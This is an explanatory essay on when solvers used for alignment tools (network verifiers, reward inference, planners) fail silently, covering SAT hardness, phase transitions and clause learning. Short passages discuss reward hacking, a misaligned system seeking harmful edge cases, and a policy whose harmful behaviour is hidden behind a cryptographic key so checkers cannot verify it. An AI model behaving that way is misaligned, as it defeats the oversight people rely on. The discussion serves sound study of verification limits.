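# Predicting when practical solvers for alignment-relevant hard problems will silently fail

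## What is a silent failure, and which alignment tools are exposed to it?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Some of that work would rely on programs that solve well-defined mathematical problems. A neural network verifier tries to prove that no input in a given range makes a network produce a forbidden output. Reward inference uses records of people's choices to compute what they seem to want. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal within given rules. In their general form, most of these problems are intractable in the worst case, meaning that on some inputs every known method takes impractically long. The programs often work anyway, and people come to rely on them.

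A silent failure is a wrong or unsupported answer that a program returns in the same form as a correct one, with no timeout, error or warning. For example, an engineer who receives a false proof from a verifier may deploy the network, whereas after a crash they would still know it was unverified.

### Satisfiability and the worst case

The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* states it as a question: given a formula of propositional logic, does a satisfying assignment exist? Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe can watch an AI agent's logs overnight, and let the variables a, b and c stand for "Ana is on duty", "Ben is on duty" and "Chloe is on duty". The rota has to meet three conditions:

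- a or b (Ana or Ben is on duty);
- not a, or c (if Ana is on duty, so is Chloe);
- not b, or not c (Ben and Chloe are never on duty together).

Each condition is a clause, and a satisfying assignment makes all of them true. Three variables allow 2³ = 8 assignments, and two of them work: Ana with Chloe, or Ben alone. A person can check eight assignments by hand, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰, so a practical solver has to rule out whole groups of them. How well this works depends on the formula.

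An instance is one concrete problem given to a solver, such as this formula. For a verifier, an instance is one network and one property to prove about it.

Computer scientists sort yes/no problems into classes by the time or memory needed to solve them. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to jigsaw puzzles, some of which are easy and others of which take a painstaking search, but which can be checked at a glance once finished. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment proves a "yes". coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has a short proof of this kind. Whether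 a formula is true under all assignments is a coNP question, since a single assignment that makes it false proves a "no". PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP and coNP.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every SAT formula would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The usual assumption, P ≠ NP, is that no such method exists.

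NP-completeness concerns worst-case running time. If P ≠ NP, then for any correct SAT algorithm, the longest running time on inputs of a given length outgrows every polynomial. The theorem doesn't establish which instances are slow, how common they are, or whether a given user will ever encounter one. The rota formula belongs to an easy family, since a polynomial-time algorithm decides SAT when no clause has more than two entries. SAT becomes NP-complete only when clauses may have three.

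Any claim about a typical instance depends on an instance distribution, the source from which instances come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* report a common observation that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of difficulty, unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. Anyone who trusts a solver because it has worked so far is making such assumptions, mainly that the instances met in use resemble those in the tests. When they differ, which is called distribution shift, a good test record is weaker evidence that the solver will work.

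### Four outcomes

A solver given the rota formula may return "Ana and Chloe on duty, Ben off". This answer is correct, and the night manager can confirm it by reading the three clauses.

Suppose the solver works through the assignments in order and stops after two attempts. It tries putting nobody on duty, then Chloe alone. Both break the first clause, so it prints "unknown". This is a visible failure, like a timeout or a crash. The manager has no rota yet, but has good reason to allow more attempts or use another program.

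If one line of the code is changed so that the solver prints "unsatisfiable" when its attempts run out, the manager will read that no rota is possible even though one exists. A correct solver would print the same word for a formula with no solution. This is a silent failure, and it comes from an incomplete solver, which may miss an existing solution or settle on an inferior one without giving any sign of it. If the formula had no solution, the altered program's answer would be correct but still unsupported, because the program never checked the other six assignments. A complete solver would always reach a correct answer given unlimited time and a correct implementation, but a bug in one can produce the same false "unsatisfiable".

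A false "satisfiable" is easier to catch than a false "unsatisfiable" because the solver returns an assignment with it, and checking that assignment against the clauses exposes the error. For "unsatisfiable", there is nothing to check unless the solver also emits a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simpler program confirm the answer.

The last outcome can occur without any fault in the solver. Suppose the manager wanted two people on duty every night but forgot to write that down. The solver returns "Ben alone", which is a correct answer to the formula, and a certificate would confirm it, but the rota is wrong. To the manager, this looks much the same as a solver that stopped too early, since both produce an answer in the normal format without any warning. A better algorithm or more computing time can fix the early stop, but only someone who knows what the rota was for can supply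 the missing rule.

### Three tools and how they can fail

Alignment tools can produce all four outcomes. For each of the three tools, the table lists the problem it solves and how it would fail silently.

| Tool | What it computes | Worst-case complexity | What a silent failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network verifier | Whether any input in a given range makes the network break a stated property | NP-complete for common networks and simple (linear) properties | "Property holds", although a violating input exists |
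| Reward inference | A reward function, that is, a numerical score for outcomes, that accounts for observed choices | Depends on the formulation: polynomial when the environment is small enough to list every state, much worse when it is not | A reward function that fits every observed choice and ranks actions wrongly in a new situation |
| Planner | A sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal | PSPACE-complete in the standard formulation, where a state is a list of true/false facts | A plan that works in the planner's model and fails in the world, or "no plan exists" when one does |

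The false "property holds" in the first row is a false guarantee. A verifier is sound if it never gives one. Reward inference differs from the other cases because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. A fast, bug-free computation can therefore still return the wrong reward function.

For the other two, hardness guarantees some failure but doesn't determine which kind. If P ≠ NP, a program that finishes in polynomial time on every instance of an NP-hard problem must decline to answer or answer wrongly on some instances, and its designers choose which. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) presents this as a trilemma for any procedure that certifies AI systems as aligned. A sound procedure certifies no misaligned system, a complete one rejects no aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. A procedure can have any two of these properties,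 but not all three.

Giving up speed, completeness or soundness leads to a different outcome for the user in each case. Verifiers that work through every case are sound and complete but may take exponential time, so they fail by timing out. Faster verifiers compute rough bounds on the network's output. They remain sound but sometimes cannot decide, and they report when this happens. A pass mark on the score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human approval, is quick to apply and always yields a verdict. However, it is not sound, and the verdict doesn't show when it is wrong.

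Agarwal illustrates the middle option with a small network that has two inputs and 32 hidden units. A bound-based verifier had to prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. It tried ten nested boxes inside that square, certified boxes covering up to 49% of the area, and returned "inconclusive" on the largest ones. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. The network had reached 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so the property may be false somewhere in the square. "Inconclusive" is the right output whether or not the property holds. Agarwal's formal definition, however, allows a verifier only two verdicts, "aligned" and "unaligned". A cautious verifier would then have to label whatever it could not decide "unaligned", and its user could not tell a real defect from a loose bound.

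The trilemma follows from the NP-completeness of network verification, which Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. Agarwal adds a second argument, that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, which is not enough to certify behaviour on infinitely many. This argument applies only to a verifier that has access to nothing but outputs. The bound-based verifier used the network's weights, so it could cover a continuous box without running the network on any point in it. Agarwal's own toy example, a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold θ, shows the same difference. No finite set of tests is guaranteed to locate θ closely enough, but a verifier with access to θ needs only one comparison.

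### What worst-case results say about alignment

Several recent papers draw much larger conclusions from theorems of this type. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of highly capable AI, partly because of complexity theory. Its central computational result is that verifying the safety of a policy, meaning any rule that maps inputs to actions, is coNP-complete. The proof takes an arbitrary logical formula with m variables and builds a policy that reads m bits, acts safely when those bits make the formula true, and acts unsafely when they make it false. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, so a fast safety checker would also be a fast way to solve a coNP-complete problem.

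Yao extends this to policies that are allowed a small error rate. A policy that fails on even one of its 2ᵐ possible inputs has an error rate of at least 2⁻ᵐ, so any tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ requires perfection, and the proof carries over. It does not cover larger tolerances. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is 29 or less, so the proof does not support Yao's claim that a requirement of one failure in a billion is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. A 29-bit input has about 537 million possible values, and a computer can run a small policy on all of them. For longer inputs, the theorem does not apply to this tolerance. Finding the exact error rate is still hard in the worst case, but sampling can estimate it. About three billion random inputs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion. The inputs would have to come from the same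 distribution as those in use, which is a demanding condition but a different kind of difficulty from coNP-completeness.

The result also explicitly assumes that the system is expressive enough to implement arbitrary logical functions and that "safe" means safe on every possible input. Yao responds to the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice by arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals would search for the edge cases itself, making every deployment a worst case. This is partly right, because an opponent who picks the instances can make any average-case record worthless. But the reply conflates two kinds of worst case. A misaligned system might well seek out inputs on which its behaviour does harm. The theorem, however, concerns policies that are hard to verify, and some person or process has to produce a policy with that structure. Yao describes one whose harmful behaviour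 is locked behind a cryptographic key. Whether ordinary training yields anything similar is an empirical question.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) measures communication instead of computing time. N agents, including both humans and AI systems, exchange messages about M objectives until, with high probability, their estimates of each objective differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any protocol needs on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. The agents are fully rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact. These assumptions strengthen the bound, because real agents could hardly do better. However, the proof relies on specially constructed objectives and does not show that the objectives people care about resemble them.

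The bound is also small when there are few objectives. Ten objectives, five agents and a tolerance of 0.01 give about 1,700 bits, up to a constant factor. The bound becomes prohibitive when the number of objectives grows with the number of possible states of the world. Nayebi constructs a case, built around a very rare state, in which agents with limited computing power that learn about one another by sampling need a number of samples exponential in the number of states. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, where a system scores well on its reward measure without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in any large state space. The practical advice is to choose a small set of objectives and concentrate oversight on the states where errors would do most harm, which requires knowing in advance which states those are.

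Other results establish even harder worst cases. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies classical theorems to show that no algorithm can decide safety for arbitrary programs, and that for a fixed finite system the question is decidable but PSPACE-hard. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that, for a simplified form of the transformer, the architecture behind language models, deciding whether two transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the worst cases need an exponential amount of memory. The paper also poses practical transformer verification as a challenge and points to substantial progress in tools for simpler networks, which suggests that the theorem does not settle whether practical verification is possible. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable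 nor Sufficient*, is deeply sceptical of alignment as a goal and cites several of these results in support, but grants that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. The results do count against a general procedure that could certify alignment under all conditions.

Someone with one verifier and one network to check needs to know when to trust the verifier's answer, and whether features measurable before it runs can predict its failure region, the set of instances on which it fails. A worst-case theorem settles neither question. The evidence has to come from running solvers on many instances of known origin and recording where they fail. SAT has by far the longest record of such experiments, but its findings are only an analogy for verifiers, reward inference and planners until someone tests those tools directly.

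## Where are random satisfiability problems hard, and why?

Random k-SAT is a procedure for generating formulas with n variables and m clauses. Each clause contains k different variables picked at random, and each of these is negated with probability one half. The clause density is m/n, so a random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and a density of 4 has 400 clauses of three variables each. Because the procedure completely specifies the distribution of instances, researchers can generate thousands of formulas at any density and record how long a solver takes. Nobody can write down a comparable procedure for the networks and environments that alignment tools will have to handle.

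### The easy-hard-easy pattern

In 1991 Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor reported that random instances of several NP-complete problems were hardest around a critical value of a measurable parameter. Others had found random formulas surprisingly easy to solve. A year later David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque studied random 3-SAT and showed that this depended on how the formulas were generated and on their density. The share of satisfiable formulas dropped steeply at a density of about 4.3, and running times peaked at the same density. *Exact Phase Transitions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, by Xu and Li, cites these experiments for the 4.3 figure.

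The solver in these experiments used a backtracking procedure that still underlies most complete solvers. It gives one variable a value, deletes the clauses which that value satisfies, and removes any entries the value makes false from the remaining clauses. If a clause has only one entry left, that entry has to be true, so the solver sets its variable without guessing. If a clause has no entries left, the solver has reached a contradiction, so it goes back to an earlier guess and tries the other value.

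At a density of 2, clauses rarely conflict and almost any series of guesses ends in a solution. At a density of 10, there is almost never a solution, but a few guesses set off a chain of forced values that soon ends in a contradiction, so each branch of the search is short. Around 4.3, most branches still fail, but they fail late, so the solver has to explore many long ones. This pattern is called easy-hard-easy. It describes typical running times, but individual formulas of the same density can take vastly different amounts of time. Random 3-SAT near the peak became a standard benchmark for solvers, and researchers now also use it to test language models.

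### Why the average number of solutions misleads

A natural way to predict where solutions run out is to count them. A given assignment violates a random 3-SAT clause only if it makes all three entries false, which has probability 1/8. It satisfies m independent clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

The expected number of solutions falls below one when the density exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The probability that a formula has a solution cannot exceed this expected number, so large formulas above 5.19 are almost always unsatisfiable. This upper bound is well above the density at which solutions actually disappear.

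Random formulas with 100 variables and 427 clauses, a density of 4.27, have about 220,000 solutions on average. Roughly half of them have no solution, so the other half must average more than 400,000.

This happens because solutions come in groups. Suppose an assignment satisfies all 427 clauses, and we flip one variable. Each clause contains that variable with probability 3/100, and a clause that contains it becomes unsatisfied with probability 1/7. The new assignment therefore satisfies every clause with probability (1 − 3/700)⁴²⁷, or about 16%. For an assignment picked without knowledge of any solution, the probability is about 2 in 10²⁵. A formula with one solution therefore tends to have many, which raises the average number of solutions across all formulas, including those that have none.

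*What makes a phase transition?* (Zweig, Palla and Vicsek, 2010) measured the effect on random formulas with 30 to 100 variables. The average number of solutions was close to the predicted value at every size. Among satisfiable formulas, the number of solutions fitted a lognormal distribution, in which a few very large values dominate the mean. A solver that returns "unsatisfiable" for a formula with an expected 220,000 solutions may therefore well be right, so the average can't be used to check its answer.

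In other problems the simple count is exact. Xu and Li designed a family of random constraint problems in which the number of values each variable can take grows with the number of variables. Two assignments then rarely agree on enough variables that, if one is a solution, the other is much more likely to be one. They proved that the transition falls exactly where the expected number of solutions is one. For 20 variables with ten values each and 95 constraints between pairs of variables, their result puts the transition where each constraint forbids about 38% of the possible value pairs. Patrick Prosser had found very hard instances at the same point in an earlier experiment.

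### Where the threshold lies

Whether a fixed threshold exists and what its value is are separate questions, and mathematicians have answered only the first for 3-SAT.

Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the transition is sharp for every clause length k. As the number of variables n grows, the probability of satisfiability falls from nearly one to nearly zero over a range of densities that shrinks to zero width. His theorem left open whether the drop settles at a fixed density. For k = 3, it might have happened near 4.2 for a million variables and near 4.1 for a billion, and kept shifting as n grew. The satisfiability conjecture was that the drop settles at a constant density for each k. Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved this in 2015 for all sufficiently large k, and confirmed the value that physicists had computed with the cavity method, a non-rigorous technique from the study of disordered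 magnets. Their proof does not cover k = 3.

Two proofs in 2026 covered every k from 3 upwards. Gaia Carenini bounded the width of the transition, meaning the number of extra clauses that take a formula from, say, 90% likely to be satisfiable down to 10%. Friedgut's theorem, with an appendix by Jean Bourgain, gives a width of at most order n/log log n, and nobody improved on this for more than 25 years. Carenini (2026), in *The Scaling Window of Random $k$-SAT*, reduced this to n/log n. That is just wider than n/(log n)^(1+δ), which, as Carenini explains, Emmanuel Abbe and Andrea Montanari had shown would have major consequences for the conjecture for any positive δ. Carenini's next paper reached n^(1/2+1/k), which is far narrower. Together with Abbe and Montanari's result, this proves that the threshold exists for every k, as Zakharov (2026) points out in *Threshold existence for random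 NAE-$k$-SAT and random hypergraph $2$-colourability*.

Shortly afterwards, OpenAI published a different proof found by an internal model. Gamarnik (2026) rewrote it for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. The proof adds random clauses one at a time and studies the last moment at which the formula still has a solution. It relies on frozen variables, which take the same value in every solution. A new clause removes all remaining solutions only if all k of its variables are frozen to the values that make their entries in the clause false. If f of the n variables are frozen, this has probability (f/2n)ᵏ.

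The first step is to show that frozen variables are rare. Averaged over the number of clauses, their expected number is at most of order n^(1/k), so the number of clauses at which the formula becomes unsatisfiable varies by at most about n^(1/2+1/k), a vanishing share of the total. The remaining step compares one large formula with two smaller ones that have no variables in common. Frozen variables may be concentrated in one of the two parts, and because xᵏ is convex, a clause confined to one part is then at least as likely to make the formula unsatisfiable as a clause drawn from all the variables. The large formula is therefore at least as likely to be satisfiable as the two small ones are jointly. So the threshold density cannot fall by more than a vanishing amount as n grows, and since it is also bounded above, it converges.

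Neither proof yields a number. Zakharov adapted the OpenAI argument to two close relatives of k-SAT, again without exact values, and the corresponding question for graph colouring is still open in general. For 3-SAT, this is what the evidence supports:

| Clause density | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3.52 | Lower bound: almost all large formulas below it are satisfiable | Derived from the analysis of simple search algorithms |
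| 4.12 to 4.17 | Estimates of the threshold from formulas with up to 200 variables | Experimental |
| 4.267 | Value predicted by the cavity method | Widely believed, unproved for k = 3 |
| 4.268 | Upper bound: almost all large formulas above it are unsatisfiable | Proved in 2026 and checked by computer |
| 5.19 | Upper bound from the average number of solutions | Proved |

Vorobyev (2026) lowered the best upper bound from 4.4898 to 4.268 in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*. The lower bound of 3.52 dates from the 2000s, when two groups reached it independently. The threshold therefore lies between 3.52 and 4.268, an interval that contains both the cavity prediction and the lower experimental estimates. Zweig and colleagues found that a threshold of 4.12 fitted their data, from formulas with up to 200 variables, much better than one of 4.267. They suspected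 that their formulas were too small. If so, the true threshold is still slightly off as a guide to where formulas of that size change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.

Vorobyev's proof shows that at a density of 4.268, even the best assignment violates a number of clauses proportional to n. But Gamarnik notes that nobody has ruled out that formulas just above the threshold have no solution yet have assignments that violate only a vanishing fraction of the clauses. An incomplete solver that returns its best attempt would score almost perfectly on such a formula, and a user who looked only at the score could mistake the attempt for a solution.

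### Why search becomes hard before solutions vanish

For large k, known efficient algorithms stop working at densities far below the one where solutions stop existing. Solutions exist up to a density of about 2ᵏ × ln 2. The best algorithm with a proven guarantee, by Amin Coja-Oghlan, finds them in polynomial time only up to about 2ᵏ × (ln k)/k. Ignoring smaller terms, the first density is about 4.6 times the second at k = 20, and about 15 times at k = 100. Between the two densities, almost every formula has a solution, but no known efficient method reliably finds one.

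If an incomplete local search solver gives up on a formula in this range and the user concludes that no solution exists, the user will be wrong nearly every time. The solver's failure is visible, but it becomes silent when the user takes "not found" to mean "does not exist."

Most explanations of the gap concern how solutions lie relative to one another. The distance between two assignments is the number of variables on which they differ. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Variable Connectivity in Random k-SAT*, worked out much of the geometry for large k, using densities of the form

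(2ᵏ/k) × (ln k + ln ln k + c).

Up to c ≈ 0.87, almost all solutions belong to one connected set. A polynomial-time algorithm can get from one typical solution to another by flipping one variable at a time, without ever violating a clause. From c ≈ 0.96, the solutions split into regions that each hold an exponentially small fraction of the total. The regions are separated by distances proportional to n, and any path of single flips between them passes through an assignment that violates a number of clauses proportional to n. This is the strong form of clustering, which Wang and colleagues call shattering. At c ≈ 1, most variables in a typical solution become rigid, which means that flipping one and reaching another solution requires changing at least a fixed fraction of all the variables.

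Rigid variables are often called frozen, but OpenAI's proof uses "frozen" for a variable that has the same value in every solution. The proof's bound on the average number of frozen variables implies that they make up a vanishing fraction of all variables at almost all densities below the threshold. A rigid variable takes both values, but in solutions that lie far apart. Rigidity plausibly explains why search fails. A solver that sets variables one after another has to commit to some values early. Where variables are rigid, it cannot repair a bad choice by adjusting a few neighbours, and the contradiction may appear only after it has set thousands more.

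Clustering starts before rigidity, however. Wang and colleagues proved that between c ≈ 0.96 and c ≈ 1, the regions are already separate, but flipping a number of variables proportional to log n is still enough to reverse any variable of a typical solution. In this range, a search can still move freely within a region.

A related geometric property, the overlap gap property, can be used to prove that certain algorithms fail. In its simplest form, any two solutions to a formula agree on either more than, say, 90% of the variables or fewer than 70%. The argument applies to stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input does. Suppose we run such an algorithm on a random formula, then replace the clauses one at a time, rerunning the algorithm after each change, until the formula is entirely new. Solutions to two unrelated formulas agree on about half of the variables, so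 the algorithm's agreement with its first answer would have to fall from 100% to about 50% in small steps, passing through the range between 90% and 70%. If the gap also holds between solutions to different formulas in this sequence, the algorithm must fail on at least one of them.

With pairs of solutions, this argument works only above half the satisfiability threshold, which for large k is far above the density where known algorithms stop working. Researchers therefore consider sets of m solutions at equal distances from one another, for which the gap begins at a density of (2ᵏ × ln 2)/m. Kızıldağ proved in *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* that the gap is absent below this density, at least when the clause length grows slowly with n. Lowering the gap to the density where known algorithms stop would thus require larger sets as k increases. Guy Bresler and Brice Huang used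 a less symmetric version of the argument to show that algorithms whose output is a low-degree polynomial of the input fail above a density of about 4.9 × 2ᵏ × (ln k)/k, which is within a constant factor of what Coja-Oghlan's algorithm achieves.

Each of these results rules out only some families of algorithms. He, Li and Yang (2026) note in *Fast almost-uniform sampling of random k-SAT solutions* that it remains a conjecture that no polynomial-time method can pass the clustering density. Clustering and overlap gaps also don't always make a problem hard. Kızıldağ mentions the binary perceptron, a simple model of a neuron with two-valued weights, whose solutions are extremely clustered at every density, including densities at which efficient algorithms find them. Some optimisation problems have an overlap gap and can still be solved by fast algorithms.

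The theorems also concern clause lengths that no practical formula has. The sampling algorithm of He and colleagues is guaranteed to work only for k of at least 2²⁰, or more than a million entries per clause. For 3-SAT the gap is much smaller. Survey propagation, a heuristic that physicists derived from the cavity method, finds solutions to formulas with a million variables at densities above 4.2. The geometry suggests where a given kind of search will become difficult, but it doesn't give numbers for small k.

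### Proving that no solution exists

Above the threshold, a complete solver has to prove that no assignment works. Backtracking solvers do this, in effect, by resolution, a single rule that derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A series of these steps that ends in an empty clause proves the formula unsatisfiable. The record of a failed backtracking search can be rewritten as a resolution proof of about the same length, so if every resolution proof for a formula is long, every backtracking search on it is slow.

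Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas require long resolution proofs of unsatisfiability. For random 3-SAT at a density of 6, for example, there is a constant ε > 0 such that, with probability approaching one, every resolution proof contains at least (1 + ε)ⁿ clauses. Paul Beame and colleagues later showed that backtracking on unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas takes time at most exponential in n divided by the density. Extra clauses help, but at any fixed density the time still grows exponentially with n, so the second "easy" in easy-hard-easy is only relative.

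Unlike most hardness results, these bounds don't depend on P ≠ NP or any other assumption. But they apply only to proofs by resolution, and other methods can do better. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gives an algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, that counts the solutions of any 3-SAT formula in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing assumption that no such algorithm exists. OpenAI refuted it the same month with a different algorithm. Both algorithms must therefore beat every resolution-based solver on large enough random formulas at a density of 6.

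Inputs "large enough" for either algorithm to beat exhaustive search are far too large for any computer. Majdoddin (2026) reports in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm overtakes exhaustive search at a density of 4.26 only beyond about 2¹⁰⁷⁶⁶ clauses, while the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with its parameters, OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every input that fits into the memory of any computer. The discoveries changed what theorists can assume about the worst case, but they did not change the running times of practical solvers.

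### Sharp transitions in easy problems

Random XORSAT shows that the sharp transition and clustered solutions seen in 3-SAT don't by themselves make a problem hard. Its clauses are equations such as x + y + z = 1, where the variables are 0 or 1 and the sum counts only as odd or even. Each random equation halves the expected number of solutions, so the average falls to one when there are as many equations as variables, a density of 1. With three variables per equation, solutions disappear earlier, at a density of about 0.918, so the average is misleading, as it is in 3-SAT. From about 0.818, the solutions form distant clusters, with many variables frozen inside each cluster.

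The problem is easy despite having all the supposed signs of hardness. Adding x + y + z = 1 to x + y + w = 0 cancels x and y and leaves z + w = 1. Repeating this step is Gaussian elimination, which solves the whole system in O(n³) steps. Local search does badly on the same instances, and resolution needs exponentially long proofs when there is no solution. The clusters obstruct methods that move from one assignment to the next, but elimination doesn't search through assignments. It does require every equation to hold exactly, though. If a few equations are wrong and the task is to satisfy as many as possible, the problem becomes NP-hard and elimination is of little help.

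The Hamiltonian cycle problem is a counterexample of another kind, because it is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a graph has a closed tour along its edges that visits every node exactly once. If edges are added at random one by one, a tour almost always first exists when the last node gets its second edge. With 1,000 nodes, this happens at around 4,400 edges. Just before that, a solver can prove that there is no tour by finding a node with fewer than two edges. Just after it, known algorithms find a tour quickly with high probability. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor had counted this problem among those with hard instances at the transition, but when Basil Vandegriend and Joseph Culberson tested random graphs there in 1998, nearly all were easy. Hard graphs exist, but they have special structure that random graphs at the transition almost never have.

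Even for 3-SAT, the peak in running time may have a simpler cause than a phase transition. Zweig and colleagues argue that it occurs because a solver deciding satisfiability stops at the first solution and explores its whole search tree only if there is none. As the density rises, the tree shrinks because the solver reaches contradictions sooner, but solutions also become scarcer, so the solver explores a larger share of the tree before finding one. The amount of searching is the tree's size multiplied by the share explored, and it peaks at an intermediate density. Zweig and colleagues also ran a program that counts all solutions and so always explores the whole tree. Its running time fell smoothly as the density rose, with no peak near the threshold.

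Zweig and colleagues also built a toy model with no clauses. It starts from 2ⁿ and repeatedly multiplies by random factors, and a formula counts as unsatisfiable once the result drops below one. The model has a sharp transition at 4.76, although the average value falls to one only at 5.19. This is weaker evidence than the counting experiment, because they adjusted the random factors to resemble those measured in real 3-SAT. The counting experiment, however, was feasible only for small formulas. They do not dispute clustering or frozen variables, and their explanation is compatible with both.

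If they are right, the hardest density depends on the question as well as on the formulas. At a density of 3, a solver finds one solution almost at once, but counting all of them takes longer than it would at 4.26. A neural network verifier faces the same asymmetry as a SAT solver, because it can stop when it finds one violating input, but if there is none, it has to cover the whole range. By analogy, it should be slowest on properties that are barely true or barely false.

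## Why do solvers succeed on many real problems, and when does that success end?

SAT solvers routinely decide hardware and software verification formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, and sometimes millions, but they can fail on a formula with a few hundred variables that was constructed to be hard. *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) attributes this difference to the large formulas encoding problems that are big but easy. Most solvers are general-purpose programs with no information about the original problem, and theory doesn't yet explain why such problems stay easy after translation into clauses. Without that explanation, a user can't tell which change in the instances will make a solver stop working.

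### How clause learning works

The best solvers extend backtracking with conflict-driven clause learning: after each contradiction, the solver adds a new clause that records the cause.

Buss and Nordström give an unsatisfiable formula with three variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y or z
3. not x or z
4. not y or not z
5. y or not z

Suppose the solver guesses that x is true. Clause 3 then forces z to be true, and clause 4 forces y to be false. Clause 5 now has no true entry, which is a contradiction. Plain backtracking would next try x false. A clause-learning solver first combines clause 5 with clause 4, which forced y to be false. Clause 5 contains y and clause 4 contains "not y", so resolution yields "not z", which the solver adds as clause 6. It then undoes its guess. With z false, clause 3 forces x to be false, clause 1 forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails. No guesses remain to undo,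 so the formula is unsatisfiable.

The learned clause saves almost no work with three variables, but it can save much more in a larger formula. Suppose the five clauses are part of such a formula, and the solver has already guessed values for 20 unrelated variables. Plain backtracking could try up to 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of those guesses and reach the same contradiction each time. The clause "not z" mentions none of those variables, so a clause-learning solver can jump back past all 20 guesses.

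Every learned clause follows from earlier ones by resolution, so long resolution proofs limit solvers that learn clauses just as they limit backtracking. No rule for choosing variables or learning clauses avoids this limit, as Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*. The solver succeeds only if a short proof exists and the solver finds it. Large random formulas above the satisfiability threshold have no short resolution proofs, so researchers have looked for a property that real formulas have and random ones lack.

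### Backdoors

Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, proposed that a few variables account for most of a formula's difficulty. They define a backdoor relative to a sub-solver, a fast procedure that settles some formulas and returns no answer on the rest. A set of variables is a backdoor if at least one choice of values for them leaves a formula that the sub-solver can satisfy. It is a strong backdoor if every choice leaves a formula that the sub-solver can settle, so the idea also covers unsatisfiable formulas. Given a strong backdoor of 12 variables, 2¹² = 4,096 runs of the sub-solver would settle the formula.

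Williams and colleagues measured backdoors of the weaker kind in five satisfiable formulas. They found one of 12 variables in a delivery-planning formula with 6,783. The largest in the five formulas had 53 variables, out of 8,704. For random 3-SAT, *Randomness and Structure* (Gomes and Walsh, 2006) reports backdoors of roughly 30% of the variables. A random formula with 300 variables would then have a backdoor of about 90, with some 10²⁷ combinations of values.

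These measurements came from successful runs. The researchers recorded how few variables a solver had set before simplification completed the solution, which nobody can do in advance. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to pick 12 variables out of 6,783, so a blind search for the backdoor would be hopeless. Williams and colleagues proved that a solver with restarts takes polynomial time if the backdoor's size is at most proportional to log n and the solver's rule for picking the next variable hits the backdoor with at least a constant probability at each step. The result depends heavily on that second condition. Even knowing the backdoor may not be enough, since *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) describes backdoors that are easy to find but whose variables are hard to set correctly.

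The evidence that backdoor size predicts running time is weak. Mull and colleagues mention experiments that found a correlation, but doubt that the formulas were representative, because estimating backdoor sizes takes so much computation. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) cites other experiments that found no strong correlation. Backdoors explain how a solver can finish quickly, but rarely help predict whether it will. The exceptions are problems whose form guarantees a small backdoor. Gomes and Walsh report that Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues proved that certain families of planning problems have strong backdoors of size proportional to log n.

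### Treewidth and communities

Other explanations use a graph with one node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. Treewidth measures how far this graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for a chain in which each variable shares clauses only with its neighbours, and n − 1 for a formula with n variables in which every pair shares a clause. When treewidth is low, a dedicated algorithm can work through the formula piece by piece in time exponential only in the treewidth. Computing treewidth exactly is NP-hard, but heuristics give upper bounds before solving starts.

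The guarantee for low treewidth therefore applies to an algorithm that clause-learning solvers don't use. Li and colleagues note that many industrial formulas have high treewidth but are easy to solve, and that treewidth alone correlates poorly with solving time.

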